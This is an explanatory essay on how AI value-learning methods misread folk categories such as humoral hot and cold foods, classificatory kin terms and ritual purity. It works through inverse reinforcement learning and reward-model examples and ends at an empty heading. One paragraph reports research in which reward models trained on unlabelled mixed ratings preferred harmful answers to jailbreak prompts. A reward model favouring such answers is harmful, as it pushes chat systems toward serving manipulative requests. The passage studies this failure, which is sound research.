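# How AI systems misread culturally specific concepts that look literal

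## What are concepts that look literal, and why do they matter for value learning?

Many ordinary words seem to name a plain physical or biological fact. *Hot* seems to be about temperature, *mother* about birth, and *pure*, when said of water, about what the water contains. In some communities, speakers apply the nearest equivalents of these words by a different rule, which they learn as children and rarely need to explain. A translator who uses the English word can produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning. AI systems are now built to infer what people want from what they say, do and choose, and a system that makes the same mistake may act on it.

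In China, lychee is classed as a hot food and roast duck as a cold one, even though people eat lychee cold and roast duck hot. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe these classes, which come from Traditional Chinese Medicine, in *Culture-based metaphorical temperature affects food choices*. A hot-natured food supposedly warms the body after digestion and a cold-natured food cools it, regardless of serving temperature or calorie content.

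In Hawaiian-type kinship systems, a child has several mothers, because the term covers both the woman who gave birth and her sisters. Anthropologists call such a system classificatory because it uses one term for relatives whom English distinguishes. *Kinship Data Benchmark for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) uses this rule to test whether language models can reason about kinship without relying on biological definitions.

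At Banaras (also called Varanasi), a pilgrimage city in northern India, urban sewage runs into the Ganges beneath the steps from which pilgrims bathe. In *Idioms of Degeneracy* (1998), the anthropologist Kelly Alley reports that the priests who serve those pilgrims freely admitted to her that the river was filthy. They revere the river as the goddess Ganga, and they held that she could not be impure even if the river was dirty.

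Hot foods, mothers and pure rivers are folk categories, which are classes of things that a community uses in daily life, with their own rules of membership. These rules may be very different from English dictionary definitions. *An ethnographic study of salt use and humoral concepts*, which concerns Latino farm workers in California, reports one explanation of the hot and cold classes, in which a food that relieves a hot illness is cold by definition. If that is right, a food's temperature does not determine its class, and people who use the classes would not measure it to classify the food.

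A literal reading takes a word in the plain sense of its nearest English equivalent. The term is a little unfair to the speakers, because it implies that they are speaking figuratively. A priest who calls the Ganga pure means it as literally as a chemist would. The mistake is to assume that the chemist's sense is the only literal one.

### Insiders' and outsiders' descriptions

Anthropologists call a description *emic* if it uses the distinctions that members of a community treat as significant, and *etic* if it uses a scheme that the researcher brings in to compare communities. The linguist Kenneth Pike coined both words in the 1950s by dropping the first part of *phonemic* and *phonetic*. *Emic and etic* (Mostowlansky and Rota, 2020) traces this history in detail. A Scot and a Londoner pronounce the *r* in *great* quite differently, and a phonetician will write down the difference, but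 English speakers hear the same word.

Kin terms show why the emic/etic distinction is useful. In Kayardild, an Australian language, the emic description of *kularrint* is "opposite-sex sibling". The etic description, "a man's sister and a woman's brother", is clumsier, but it places the word at two positions on a genealogical grid. Passmore, Barth and colleagues (2023) used this grid for *Kinbank*, a database of kin terms from 1,229 languages, because it let them compare one language with another. English kin terms such as *brother* are also local categories, and the researchers rejected them for this purpose as inaccurate and ethnocentric.

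In these terms, a literal reader treats an emic category of English speakers as though it were neutral. Pike suspected that even researchers' etic categories were only the emic categories of the scientific community. Marvin Harris, the anthropologist who did most to popularise the terms, replied that this would make a science of social life impossible. Whichever of them is right, the English word "mother" is a poor standard for judging who counts as a mother in other cultures.

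The emic description is not always the one to trust, either. Harris studied farmers in southern India who said they fed male and female calves alike, but the male calves died significantly more often. The farmers had no use for male draught animals, and their religion banned killing cattle. Harris argued that they were culling the males by pulling them from their mothers' teats. A system would have to learn from both the farmers' statements and the deaths to pick up both the culling and the ban, which the farmers presumably also cared about.

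Mostowlansky and Rota warn against equating "emic" with "what a local person says", because the term concerns how someone builds a description, not who builds it. Alley's priests, for example, tended to call the corpses in the river *gandagi*, or filth, when they spoke with people who seemed to hold a scientific view, while mocking that view. A system that recorded their remarks as the authentic local opinion would partly be recording an imitation of the visitor's opinion.

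### Three errors and their opposite

An AI system that reads a concept literally can focus on the wrong property of a thing, misjudge what belongs to a class, or misunderstand the role the classification plays in people's lives.

An observer who reads "hot" as high temperature picks the *wrong property* and may be unable to explain people's food choices. Yu and colleagues asked 150 Chinese adults to imagine feeling either "bodily hot" or "bodily cold" in surroundings of normal temperature, and then to choose a dish and a dessert for dinner. The options were lamb jelly or crab jelly, and red bean pudding or mung bean pudding, all of them cold. Participants who imagined feeling cold chose the hot-natured option (lamb, red bean) 87% of the time, compared with 24% for those who imagined feeling hot. Serving temperature cannot explain the difference, because it did not vary. The effect is probably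 smaller at a real dinner table, because the participants only imagined their condition and were told to take it into account.

A *wrong boundary* lets too many things into a class or keeps some out. Hindi has *tau* for a father's elder brother and *chacha* for his younger brother, while English uses *uncle* for both. *Recognized but Not Produced* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) discusses such cases as lexical gaps, where one language lacks a single word for a concept that another language names. With Hawaiian-type "mother", the English class is too small. This is also a cultural override, where the community's rule gives a different answer from the biological relation. If an employee asks for leave to bury her mother and asks again two years later, a personnel system that allows each person only one mother will flag the second request as possible fraud. Boundaries may also shift with the occasion.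 Passmore and colleagues mostly collected the terms people use to refer to relatives and left out many of the terms used to address them, partly because speakers politely call unrelated elders "uncle" and "aunt".

In the *wrong role* case, the reader may know which things belong to the class but misjudge what the classification is for. The clearest example is mistaking ritual purity for hygiene. Hindi speakers have two pairs of words for material cleanness (*saf* and *ganda*, *svaccha* and *asvaccha*) and two more for purity of soul, heart and cosmos (*shuddha* and *ashuddha*, *pavitra* and *apavitra*). Alley uses an example from the anthropologist M. N. Srinivas, in which a ritually pure robe may be very dirty and snow-white clothes may be impure.

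A system that misses this may wrongly conclude that people who call the Ganga pure think the water is safe, or that they do not mind sewage. Two of the three leading priests at the steps that Alley studied rarely bathed there and recommended cleaner spots, which is evidence against both conclusions. The India Forum's *The Sacred River and the Secular Failure*, which draws on more recent fieldwork (thirty interviews and two group discussions in Varanasi in the second half of 2023), similarly describes people who cite official pollution measurements and still regard a daily immersion as a spiritual necessity.

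Alley found that residents sometimes use the words interchangeably, so *shuddha* water may be good both to worship and to drink. She also notes that the priests make their living from pilgrims, so they benefit financially from the belief that sewage cannot defile the river. Neither point eliminates the distinction, but both are reasons not to treat it as a fixed rule of translation.

The opposite error, *over-reading*, is to find a hidden system or symbol where people are speaking plainly. In the group discussions behind *Menstrual food restrictions and taboos*, participants from the Temiar, an indigenous people of Malaysia, talked about what a particular food would do to a baby, a mother or a father, and the usual answer was *sawan*, or illness. No participant sorted the forbidden foods into hot and cold classes, although earlier studies in Southeast Asia had traced certain food taboos to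 those classes and an observer might well expect the same of the Temiar. The one exception concerned glutinous rice, which would supposedly make a menstruating woman feel cold, and it came from a settlement in close contact with other cultures.

Yu and colleagues call the hot and cold natures of food "metaphorical temperature", which distinguishes them from what a thermometer measures. Even this careful label can lead readers to think the belief is only figurative. People who hold the belief don't regard it as a metaphor, whether or not it is true, and a person who eats lamb to warm up expects to be warmer. The belief is also definite enough to investigate in a laboratory. *Pro-inflammatory effects of a litchi protein extract in murine RAW264.7 macrophages* looks in mouse immune cells for a mechanism behind the burning lips and fever that eating too much lychee is said to cause.

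### Why the reader gets no warning

Idioms also mean something other than what their words suggest, but a reader who takes an idiom literally, such as "it is raining cats and dogs", usually gets nonsense, which warns them that they have misread it. Readers can also tell when they are missing a fact. Sun and Kazakov mention the Turkish word *bacanak*, which means a man's wife's sister's husband. Someone who has never seen the word knows that it is new to them and can look it up.

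"My mother is visiting", "lychee is hot" and "the river is pure" offer no such help. Each translates easily into a sentence that could be true, so the reader has no reason to look for another meaning. Specialists have made the same mistake. Alley complains that scholars of Hindu caste and ritual came to use "impurity" and "pollution" interchangeably in English, which obscured the difference between ritual impurity and material dirt. She stopped using "pollution" in its religious sense. If specialists could lose the distinction in translation, a machine that learns largely from translations and English prose is unlikely to find it unaided.

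### Where a concept enters value learning

Value learning means inferring what people want or consider important from their behaviour, statements or ratings, so that a system can act on it. The point at which a concept can be misread depends on which kind of evidence the system uses.

The usual way to learn values from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system observes what someone does and infers the reward, or goal, that would make it sensible. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. Alice wants coffee and would much rather buy it at the bakery than at the fast-food place. But the bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through a building she does not know is unlocked, so she settles for fast food. An observer who knows the building is unlocked, and assumes that Alice does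 too, concludes that she prefers fast food. Concepts affect the inference through this assumption about how she saw the situation. Rane and colleagues call the simplified picture a person uses to plan a *construal*. In their simulations, an algorithm that ignored construals confidently inferred the wrong preference.

Alice knows less than her observer, but with folk categories the observer more often lacks a concept. This is harder to fix because the system has to acquire that concept. For example, a system might watch what a Chinese person eats for a year and describe the meals only by ingredient and serving temperature. It would see lamb in winter and crab in summer, and either conclude that the person's tastes are fickle or average the two into a mild liking for both. It could not infer that the person is consistently trying to keep their body in balance.

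Ratings work differently. People compare two answers from a chat system and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and developers use its score to train the chat system. The rater may use the concept to judge the answers, but the data records only the pick, not the reason for it. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) argues that a preference for a whole literary essay gives a model little information about whether the evidence, the contextual assumption or the inference was at fault. Suppose a user asks what to eat to cool down, and the two answers recommend iced cola and a bowl of warm mung bean soup. A rater who classes foods as hot- or cold-natured picks the soup, since mung beans are cold-natured. The reward model may instead learn to score sugary foods lower or home cooking higher. A rater without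 the concept picks the cola, and the literal reading goes into the training data as the right answer.

Misreadings can first enter through text. Language models begin by learning to predict words across enormous collections of writing, so what they learn about "pure" or "mother" depends on how the writers used the word. Hershcovich and colleagues observe that the same phrase can mean different things in different contexts, so a common meaning may easily crowd out a rare one. Stating the intended meaning outright doesn't always prevent this. When Pardasani and Singh asked for Hindi messages to a maternal grandmother, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, produced *dadiji*, the word for a father's mother.

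Developers generally train a chat system on text first and on ratings afterwards, so raters choose between answers that already use the categories the model learned from text. If "cooling" means cold from the refrigerator in both answers, choosing either one won't teach the model another meaning.

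## How does a misread concept become a misread value?

A misread concept becomes a misread value when an observer mistakes a difference in how someone sees a situation for a difference in what they want. Young children, for example, believe that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child who protests about getting the short glass may want fair shares, just as the adult does, but an adult who has forgotten how children judge glasses could easily decide that the child is greedy. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use this example to argue that people and AI systems need to understand the world through the same concepts before anyone can hope to align their values. They call this *concept alignment*.

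Rane and colleagues had already put a version of the argument into mathematics, in the paper that features Alice and the bakery.

### Inferring the goal and the construal together

In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer starts with several candidate rewards and a prior probability for each. It then watches a trajectory, ζ, which is the sequence of situations the person was in and the actions they took, and updates the probability of each reward R by Bayes' rule:

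P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) × P(R) / P(ζ)

The difficult term is P(ζ | R), the probability that someone with reward R would have acted this way. The observer can only calculate it by assuming something about how people plan. Normally it assumes that they choose the best action most of the time and that they know the task's dynamics, T, meaning what happens after each action. Rane and colleagues keep the first assumption and drop the second. In their version the person plans with construed dynamics, T̃, which may leave things out, and the observer infers the reward and the construal at once:

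P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

They compared the two kinds of observer in gridworlds, which are small mazes made of squares. Each maze has a pink goal, a yellow goal and some three-by-three blocks. Some blocks have a notch, a lighter square that a walker can pass through. Four simulated walkers each crossed three mazes. Two understood notches and two treated every block as solid, and in each pair one preferred pink and the other yellow.

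The hard case is the walker who prefers pink but ignores notches. In two of the mazes she can't see a way to the pink goal, so she visits yellow twice and pink once. The standard observer interprets these visits using the true dynamics and infers with high confidence that she prefers yellow. The joint observer correctly infers that she prefers pink, because a walker who preferred yellow would have had no reason to go to pink in the remaining maze.

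If notches had guarded the pink goal in all three mazes, a taste for yellow would have explained her paths just as well as a blindness to notches, and the joint observer would have had to rely on its priors. This problem is general. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an observer cannot learn both a person's reward and their way of planning from a single data set just by favouring the simplest combination of the two.

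Rane and colleagues also showed the paths to 100 people and asked them whether each walker had realised that notches were passable and whether they preferred pink. In the three easy cases, 98% or 99% of participants got the preference right, compared with 70% in the hard case. Their answers correlated more strongly with the joint observer's (0.97) than with the standard observer's (0.76). However, each correlation uses four data points, and only the hard case clearly distinguishes the two observers.

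The instructions had also warned participants that notches are hard to see and that walkers might not be paying attention to them. So the study is good evidence that most people can use a construal once someone has pointed it out, but much weaker evidence that they would think of it themselves. The researchers gave the joint observer even more help by writing both construals into it by hand. They acknowledge that this would be inadequate in real settings, which have countless more features.

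### How large can the error be?

To estimate the damage from ignoring construals, Rane and colleagues borrow a result from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. Viano and colleagues were thinking of cases such as a self-driving car that learns from demonstrations on a car with different technical characteristics. Their theorem limits how much worse the learner can do because of the difference:

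performance gap ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes, and R_max is the largest reward available in one step. Each combination of situation and action has a total, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and the construed probabilities of what happens next. The mismatch is the largest of these totals. A mismatch of 0.1 is small, and could mean that the person is wrong by five percentage points about which of two things will happen.

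With γ = 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and a mismatch of 0.1, the bound on lost reward is (0.9 × 1 / 0.01) × 0.1 = 9. The maximum total reward in this task is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the theorem doesn't rule out losing 90% of it to a small misunderstanding.

But an upper bound of 9 only means that the loss can't exceed 9. The actual loss could be 9, 1 or zero. Both papers call the bound tight, and Viano and colleagues support this with an example in which the loss is γ / (1 − γ) × mismatch. With the numbers above, that loss is 0.9, a tenth of the bound. The example shows that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, but it doesn't show a loss anywhere near 9.

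The bound is also too loose to be useful for the notches. A walker who thinks a notch is solid is completely wrong about what happens when she steps into it, so the mismatch is 2, the largest possible value. The bound is then 180, but nobody can earn more than 10 in the task. The evidence that ignoring construals does harm in this case comes from the simulations.

An observer can act well in one environment while holding the wrong view of what someone wants, so even a small bound on performance would not rule out that error. Skalse and Abate measure the error in the reward itself on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the true and inferred rewards rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. They prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the dynamics a person plans with, the standard methods can't guarantee an error below 0.5, which is very large. This is because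 many different rewards predict the same behaviour under one set of dynamics but different behaviour under another.

This too is a worst case. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, agree that small, carefully constructed biases can produce arbitrarily large errors. But they also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions is opaque and that nobody has shown it to hold in typical cases.

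Chan, Critch and Dragan's simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) are more encouraging. In them, an observer who knew the type of a person's irrationality, such as short-sightedness, but was wrong about its degree often did much better than one who assumed ordinary noisy rationality. If folk categories behave similarly, an observer who knows that someone calls foods hot or cold by their effect on the body could misclassify several foods and still learn more about that person than an observer who classifies them by temperature.

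### Lamb, crab and a missing hypothesis

Every observer in the gridworld at least has a map that includes the notches. An invented example, using two dishes from the experiment by Yu and colleagues, illustrates what happens when an observer lacks the concept altogether.

A canteen serves hot-natured lamb and cold-natured crab, both straight from the refrigerator. Over five days, a woman picks lamb on the three days when she feels "bodily cold" and crab on the two days when she feels "bodily hot". An observer considers three explanations. If she chooses by physical temperature, she has no reason to favour either dish and picks each with probability 0.5. If she prefers lamb, she picks it with probability 0.8 every day. If she is restoring her humoral balance, she picks lamb with probability 0.8 when she feels cold and crab with probability 0.8 when she feels hot.

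The observer multiplies the probabilities of the five choices under each explanation. With equal priors, it then divides each product by the sum of the products to get that explanation's posterior probability.

| Explanation | Probability of the five choices | Posterior | Posterior if the observer lacks the idea of balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical temperature decides | 0.5⁵ = 0.031 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
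| She prefers lamb | 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.020 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| She restores humoral balance | 0.8⁵ = 0.328 | 0.86 | – |

Suppose she feels hot on the sixth day. Under the balance hypothesis, the chance that she chooses lamb is 0.2. An observer without that hypothesis calculates the chance as 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.8, or about 0.62. If it orders lunch for her, it will order lamb, the dish she most wants to avoid.

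More data makes this observer more confident but doesn't correct its mistake. After fifty meals in the same proportions, it would be almost 99% sure that physical temperature determines what she eats, and it would treat her choices as coin tosses. If she instead felt cold on four days out of five, perhaps because the observer watched her through a winter, then after fifty meals it would put the odds that she prefers lamb at about 15,000 to 1. It would then predict an 80% chance that she chooses lamb on a hot day.

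An observer who doubts the balance hypothesis does much better than one who doesn't know of it. If the observer gives the hypothesis a prior of only 5% and splits the rest equally among the alternatives, observing five meals raises its probability to 40%. If the prior is zero, the probability stays at zero however many meals the observer sees.

The example makes the inference easier than it would be in practice. It assumes that the observer knows how the woman felt each day, but a real system might have only the canteen's receipts, and from those the balance hypothesis predicts only a mixture of lamb and crab. The example also leaves out rival hypotheses. If her cold days all fell in January, "she likes lamb in winter" would explain her choices equally well, and the observer would need to see what she eats when she feels cold in July to distinguish the two.

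### Belief, description or value

An observer who settles on the balance hypothesis still doesn't know exactly what the woman values, because the five meals are equally likely under two explanations. She may just want to feel well and believe that lamb will warm her. The concept is then part of her *beliefs about cause and effect*, and she would presumably change her lunch if someone convinced her that lamb doesn't warm her. Or she may care about keeping the balance for its own sake, as part of living properly. The concept is then part of *what she values*, and learning that lamb doesn't warm her would matter less.

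A concept can also enter a value judgment through the description of the situation. The employee who asks for leave to bury a second mother may agree with the personnel department about what a funeral is and how much a mother's death matters, but disagree about whether this is a mother's funeral.

The construed dynamics T̃ capture beliefs about cause and effect. They are less suited to the other two cases, because the observer and the person share one list of possible situations and differ only over which situations lead to which. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) provides a framework that can represent all three. The framework assumes that a person sees events in terms of *features*, believes each feature is present to some degree, and likes or dislikes it to some degree. The person's rating of an event is the sum, over all features,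 of believed strength times liking.

In one example, a child rates four stories, and the observer knows that children care about four features: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear | Scary | Moral lessons | Child's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

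The four equations with four unknowns have one solution: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. The child likes scary stories and dislikes being preached at.

Now suppose the observer has no concept of a moral lesson, so its table lacks that column. No set of likings now fits the ratings exactly, and the best least-squares fit is −3 for rule-breaking, 1.3 for non-linear storytelling and 0 for scariness. The observer misses the child's dislike of moral lessons and also concludes that she is indifferent to scary stories, because the only scary one had a moral. When an observer lacks a concept, it attributes the value attached to that concept to whatever features occurred alongside it.

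Lang and Forré also describe a subtler failure, in which the concept is on the list but no rating depends on it. For example, an evaluator rates pieces of computer code and doesn't notice that one has a security vulnerability. The ratings then don't reflect how the evaluator feels about vulnerabilities, so an inferred reward that gives vulnerabilities a positive value fits the data perfectly.

Adding one example in which the evaluator does spot a vulnerability solves the problem, provided the observer knows what the evaluator believed about each piece of code. This works even though the evaluator is still wrong about the other piece. For folk categories, this means the observer can learn from a belief without sharing it. A system can learn what the woman in the canteen wants without accepting that lamb warms the body, as long as it knows she thinks so. But the framework is purely theoretical,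 and it assumes that values simply add up across features.

### When the evidence is a set of ratings

Chat systems learn from ratings more than from watching people eat lunch. A reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores r of two answers into the probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If p is the probability that a rater prefers A, then A's score minus B's is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is positive when most raters prefer A and negative when most prefer B.

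In another invented case, someone receives an offer that etiquette required the other person to make, as happens in Persian courtesy, and asks a chat system how to respond. Raters compare two answers, one that advises accepting and one that advises declining politely. Of the raters from outside the culture, 70% favour accepting, compared with 10% of insiders, who recognise the ritual. If outsiders make up 80% of the raters, 58% of all raters favour accepting (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58).

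The reward model therefore learns a difference of ln(0.58 / 0.42), or about +0.32. Ratings from insiders alone would have given ln(0.1 / 0.9), or about −2.2. The learned reward has the wrong sign for insiders, and training on it will push the chat system towards accepting. More ratings from the same mix of people would only make the +0.32 estimate more precise. The sign would change only if insiders made up more than a third of the raters.

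Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rating but isn't an input to the reward model. Here, the hidden context is whether the rater knows the ritual. They prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the alternatives. Borda count is the same as majority rule when there are only two answers.

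Borda count ignores how much is at stake for each voter. In the paper's hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot stops mentioning a grant for low-income students because most of its users are well off and find the information slightly annoying. The paper also proves that no method can reliably recover the average benefit to users from users' comparisons alone, however many it has. Still, it says that always letting the most intense preferences win could be dangerous.

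A majority vote is at least a defensible compromise for differences of taste, but the outsiders voting on the ritual offer have misunderstood it. Including the user's Tehran location in the reward model's input might not help if the outside raters would still advise accepting the offer.

Experiments with language models suggest that hidden context affects which answers a reward model prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public data set in which some raters had judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chat system into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness ratings preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds of rating without labels to distinguish them.

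Actual reward models may also score contested answers further apart than the formula implies. A pooled preference of 58% should produce a small difference in score, which would at least indicate that raters disagreed. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models produced about as large a difference for contested pairs of answers as for pairs on which raters agreed, even when the training data included every rater's label.

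*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the effect of a reward model's score for an answer depends partly on how likely the chat system was to give that answer before training on ratings. If the system's earlier training data has few examples of people declining a ritual offer in English, the polite refusal starts out less likely.

### From gridworlds to language models

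The bound on performance doesn't carry over to training on human feedback. *From r to Q* (2024) describes a language model in the same terms as a gridworld. The situation is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one) to the end. Nobody can misconstrue these dynamics, so the mismatch is zero. The bound also divides by zero when the discount factor γ is 1, and *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) notes that training on human feedback uses that value and treats each answer as a single action with a single reward.

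Raters prefer one answer to another because of what they think will happen after the text ends, when the user drinks the iced cola or accepts the offer. The formal description of the training doesn't include those events. As in the gridworld, a system that cannot represent how people saw a choice will explain the choice by something it can represent. The arguments about missing features and hidden context are better guides to language models than the bound is, because they don't depend on dynamics.

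Language models also act as observers, for instance when an assistant works out a user's tastes from past purchases. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) tested this ability and found it reliable in some regions of the problem and persistently poor in others. Like standard economics, the study treats choices as revealing preferences, so it doesn't show how a model would interpret someone like Alice, whose choice mainly showed that she didn't know about a door.

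A language model has one advantage over the observers in the gridworld, which had only the construals that researchers gave them. Its training text probably includes cookbooks and medical writing that describe hot-natured and cold-natured foods, so its prior for the balance hypothesis is probably above zero. The model may still fail to consider that hypothesis when a user mentions only that lunch was cold.

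## What do "hot" and "cold" mean in humoral systems, and do language models know?

In humoral systems, "hot" and "cold" describe what a food, herb or illness does to the body. The systems are named after the humours, the four bodily fluids of ancient Greek medicine, each classed as hot or cold and as wet or dry. Persian medicine descends from the Greek. Chinese and Indian medicine have their own theories, but anthropologists often discuss all these traditions together because the everyday practice is similar. People class foods and ailments as hot or cold and treat an ailment with foods of the opposite kind.

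### What people class, and how they restore balance

In Chinese medicine, a herb has one of four natures (hot, warm, cool or cold) or counts as neutral. Its nature is separate from its flavour. *LingShu* (2026), a database that links Chinese medicine with modern biomedicine, lists ginseng as sweet, slightly bitter and slightly warm.

The body has hot and cold states too. The "bodily hot" state in the experiments by Yu and colleagues is *shàng huǒ*, literally "rising fire", and its common symptoms include thirst, flushing and headaches. "Bodily cold" often means cold hands and feet, low energy and fatigue. People counter either state by eating food of the opposite nature, and eating too much hot or cold food supposedly causes the matching state. Many people also adjust their diet to the season, eating ginger and onion in winter and cucumber and tomato in summer.

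Iranians describe both foods and people's temperaments as *garm* (hot) or *sard* (cold), so a dish that suits one family member may upset another. Cooks also balance hot and cold ingredients within a dish. Yu and colleagues mention the pairing of cold-natured pomegranate with hot-natured walnuts. Their other Persian example, fish with yogurt, comes from a tour company's website and is probably a mistake, since many Iranians class both as cold and avoid eating them together.

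Ayurveda, the classical medicine of India, explains health as a balance of three humours, of which *pitta* is the hot one. It also assigns foods a heating or cooling potency. In everyday Hindi, people call these foods *garam* or *thanda*, the ordinary words for hot and cold to the touch. Household practice sometimes differs from the classical texts. For example, many families eat yogurt to cool down in summer, but the texts class it as heating.

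In much of Latin America, people classify foods, medicinal plants and illnesses as hot or cold, and treat an illness with foods or plants of the opposite kind. The American anthropologist George Foster argued that this system came from Spanish colonists, who brought a simplified form of Greek and Arab medicine that spread through hospitals, priests and manuals of home remedies. The Mexican historian Alfredo López Austin traced it instead to indigenous thought before the conquest, which divided the whole cosmos into hot and cold. Latin American practice mostly lacks the Greek distinction between wet and dry. López Austin considered this evidence of a separate origin, while Foster thought the distinction had dropped out as the system spread. Both may be partly right, because a Spanish system would have spread more easily among people who already had a similar one.

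### Why temperature, calories and spice do not settle the class

Yu and colleagues give four Chinese examples that rule out both serving temperature and calories as the basis of the classes:

| Food | Served | Calories | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lychee | Cold | Low | Hot |
| Cucumber salad | Cold | Low | Cold |
| Mutton soup | Hot | High | Hot |
| Roast duck | Hot | High | Cold |

Lychee and cucumber salad are alike in temperature and calories but belong to opposite classes, and so do mutton soup and roast duck.

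Spiciness is a better guide, but not a reliable one. People in most of these traditions class ginger as hot, but a pungent herb can also be cold, as mint is. *Improving TCM Question Answering through Tree-Organized Self-Reflective Retrieval with LLMs* (2025) includes an exam question about choosing cold-natured herbs for different forms of one illness, and the reference answer lists bitter-cold, pungent-cold, salty-cold and sour-cold treatments.

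### Do the classes affect what people choose?

The experiment with chilled jellies and puddings was the second of three that Yu and colleagues ran in China. The first tested 149 employees of a technology company, using warm stews (lamb or crab) and soups (red bean or mung bean). Their choices closely followed whether they had imagined being bodily hot or cold. Cramér's V, which measures association on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.61 for the stews and 0.68 for the soups.

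The third experiment used the warm dishes again with 363 older adults (average age 62) from dance clubs in a northeastern city. They chose the hot-natured option 82% of the time when they imagined being bodily cold and 28% when they imagined being bodily hot.

The published statistics for this third experiment contain an error, probably because someone copied them from the first. The chi-square values, 56.27 and 68.80, are the same in both experiments, and so are the values of Cramér's V, 0.61 and 0.68. For a choice between two options in two groups, V is calculated by dividing chi-square by the number of participants and taking the square root. The reported values of V are correct for the first experiment's 149 participants, but the third had 363, which would give 0.39 and 0.44.

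The regression results are safer to rely on because they agree with the percentages. The regression compares the log-odds of choosing a hot-natured food with the log-odds of choosing a cold-natured one. For participants who imagined being bodily cold, 82% and 18% imply a difference of ln(0.82/0.18) − ln(0.18/0.82), or about 3.03, and the reported figure is 3.07. For the other group, the percentages imply −1.89, and the reported figure is −1.88. The method seems to count each decision twice, since choosing lamb means rejecting crab, and so to overstate the precision of the results. But a difference of 54 percentage points among 363 people is too large for this to matter much.

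In the second and third experiments, participants also rated how healthy each food was "in this context". Those who imagined being bodily cold rated the hot-natured foods as healthier, and the ratings statistically explained part of their choices. This suggests that the concept is mostly a belief about cause and effect, and that people choose lamb because they expect it to be good for them. However, participants rated the foods after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice. The researchers also didn't ask about other motives, such as keeping up a family custom.

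Not all participants saw the classes as clear-cut. On a scale where 3 meant neutral and 4 slightly hot-natured, the employees gave red bean soup an average of 3.44. Chinese reference works on herbs usually class the red bean as neutral. Most people who imagined being bodily cold still preferred red bean soup to mung beans, which suggests that a food only has to be hotter-natured than the alternative to be preferred.

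### What is a correct answer when insiders disagree?

The disagreement can be much greater than this. *Cultural and cognitive mnemonics of hot versus cold classification in Tzeltal Maya* (Casagrande, 2011) reports interviews about medicinal plants with 28 Tzeltal Maya in Chiapas, southern Mexico. They largely agreed about what the plants were for, but they were unsure which were hot and which were cold, and they contradicted their own classifications 41% of the time.

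That is close to guessing. Someone who chooses between two classes by tossing a coin will contradict herself half the time. If she instead guesses "hot" for 70% of plants, she will contradict herself 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

Casagrande concluded that the hot and cold classes probably don't help people remember a plant's uses or teach them to others. Interviewees tended to recall the use before the class, and agreement about the classes barely correlated with knowledge of the uses (0.10). He suggests that the classes may instead lend symbolic authority to what people know about plants.

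The Latino farm workers said that a food is cold by definition if it relieves a hot illness. That would explain why people recall the use first. But if use alone determined the class, people who agreed about the uses should also have agreed about the classes, unless they were just as unsure which illnesses were hot.

In *The taste of heat*, Geck, Cabras and colleagues (2017) found much more order among healers of the Zoque, another people of Chiapas. The healers smelled and tasted 71 herbal drugs, then said whether each was hot or cold and what it treated. Taste and smell influenced whether they classed a drug as hot or cold, and that class was the key predictor of the drug's use, even for drugs the healers didn't recognise.

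The two findings are compatible. Healers use the classification in their work, and these healers had the drug in front of them, while Casagrande's interviewees were apparently answering from memory. A pattern can also hold across 71 drugs even if people waver on many of them.

Anyone who writes a test for a language model has to choose a gold label, the answer that counts as correct. The label could come from a textbook, most members of a community, or the person the system is meant to help. Households may classify yogurt in India and red beans in China differently from textbooks.

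If the labels came from one interview with a typical member of Casagrande's group, she would match only about 59% of them when tested again. A model that scored 59% would do as well as she does, and a much higher score would partly reflect what she happened to say in that interview.

To predict or respect a person's choices, an AI system needs to use that person's own classification of what is hot and cold, because the person chooses on that basis. The rule that hot remedies treat cold illnesses seems more stable than the classification of any particular plant. A fair test could therefore require a model to state the rule but accept several answers about a disputed plant, including that people disagree.

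### Do models take Chinese drug names literally?

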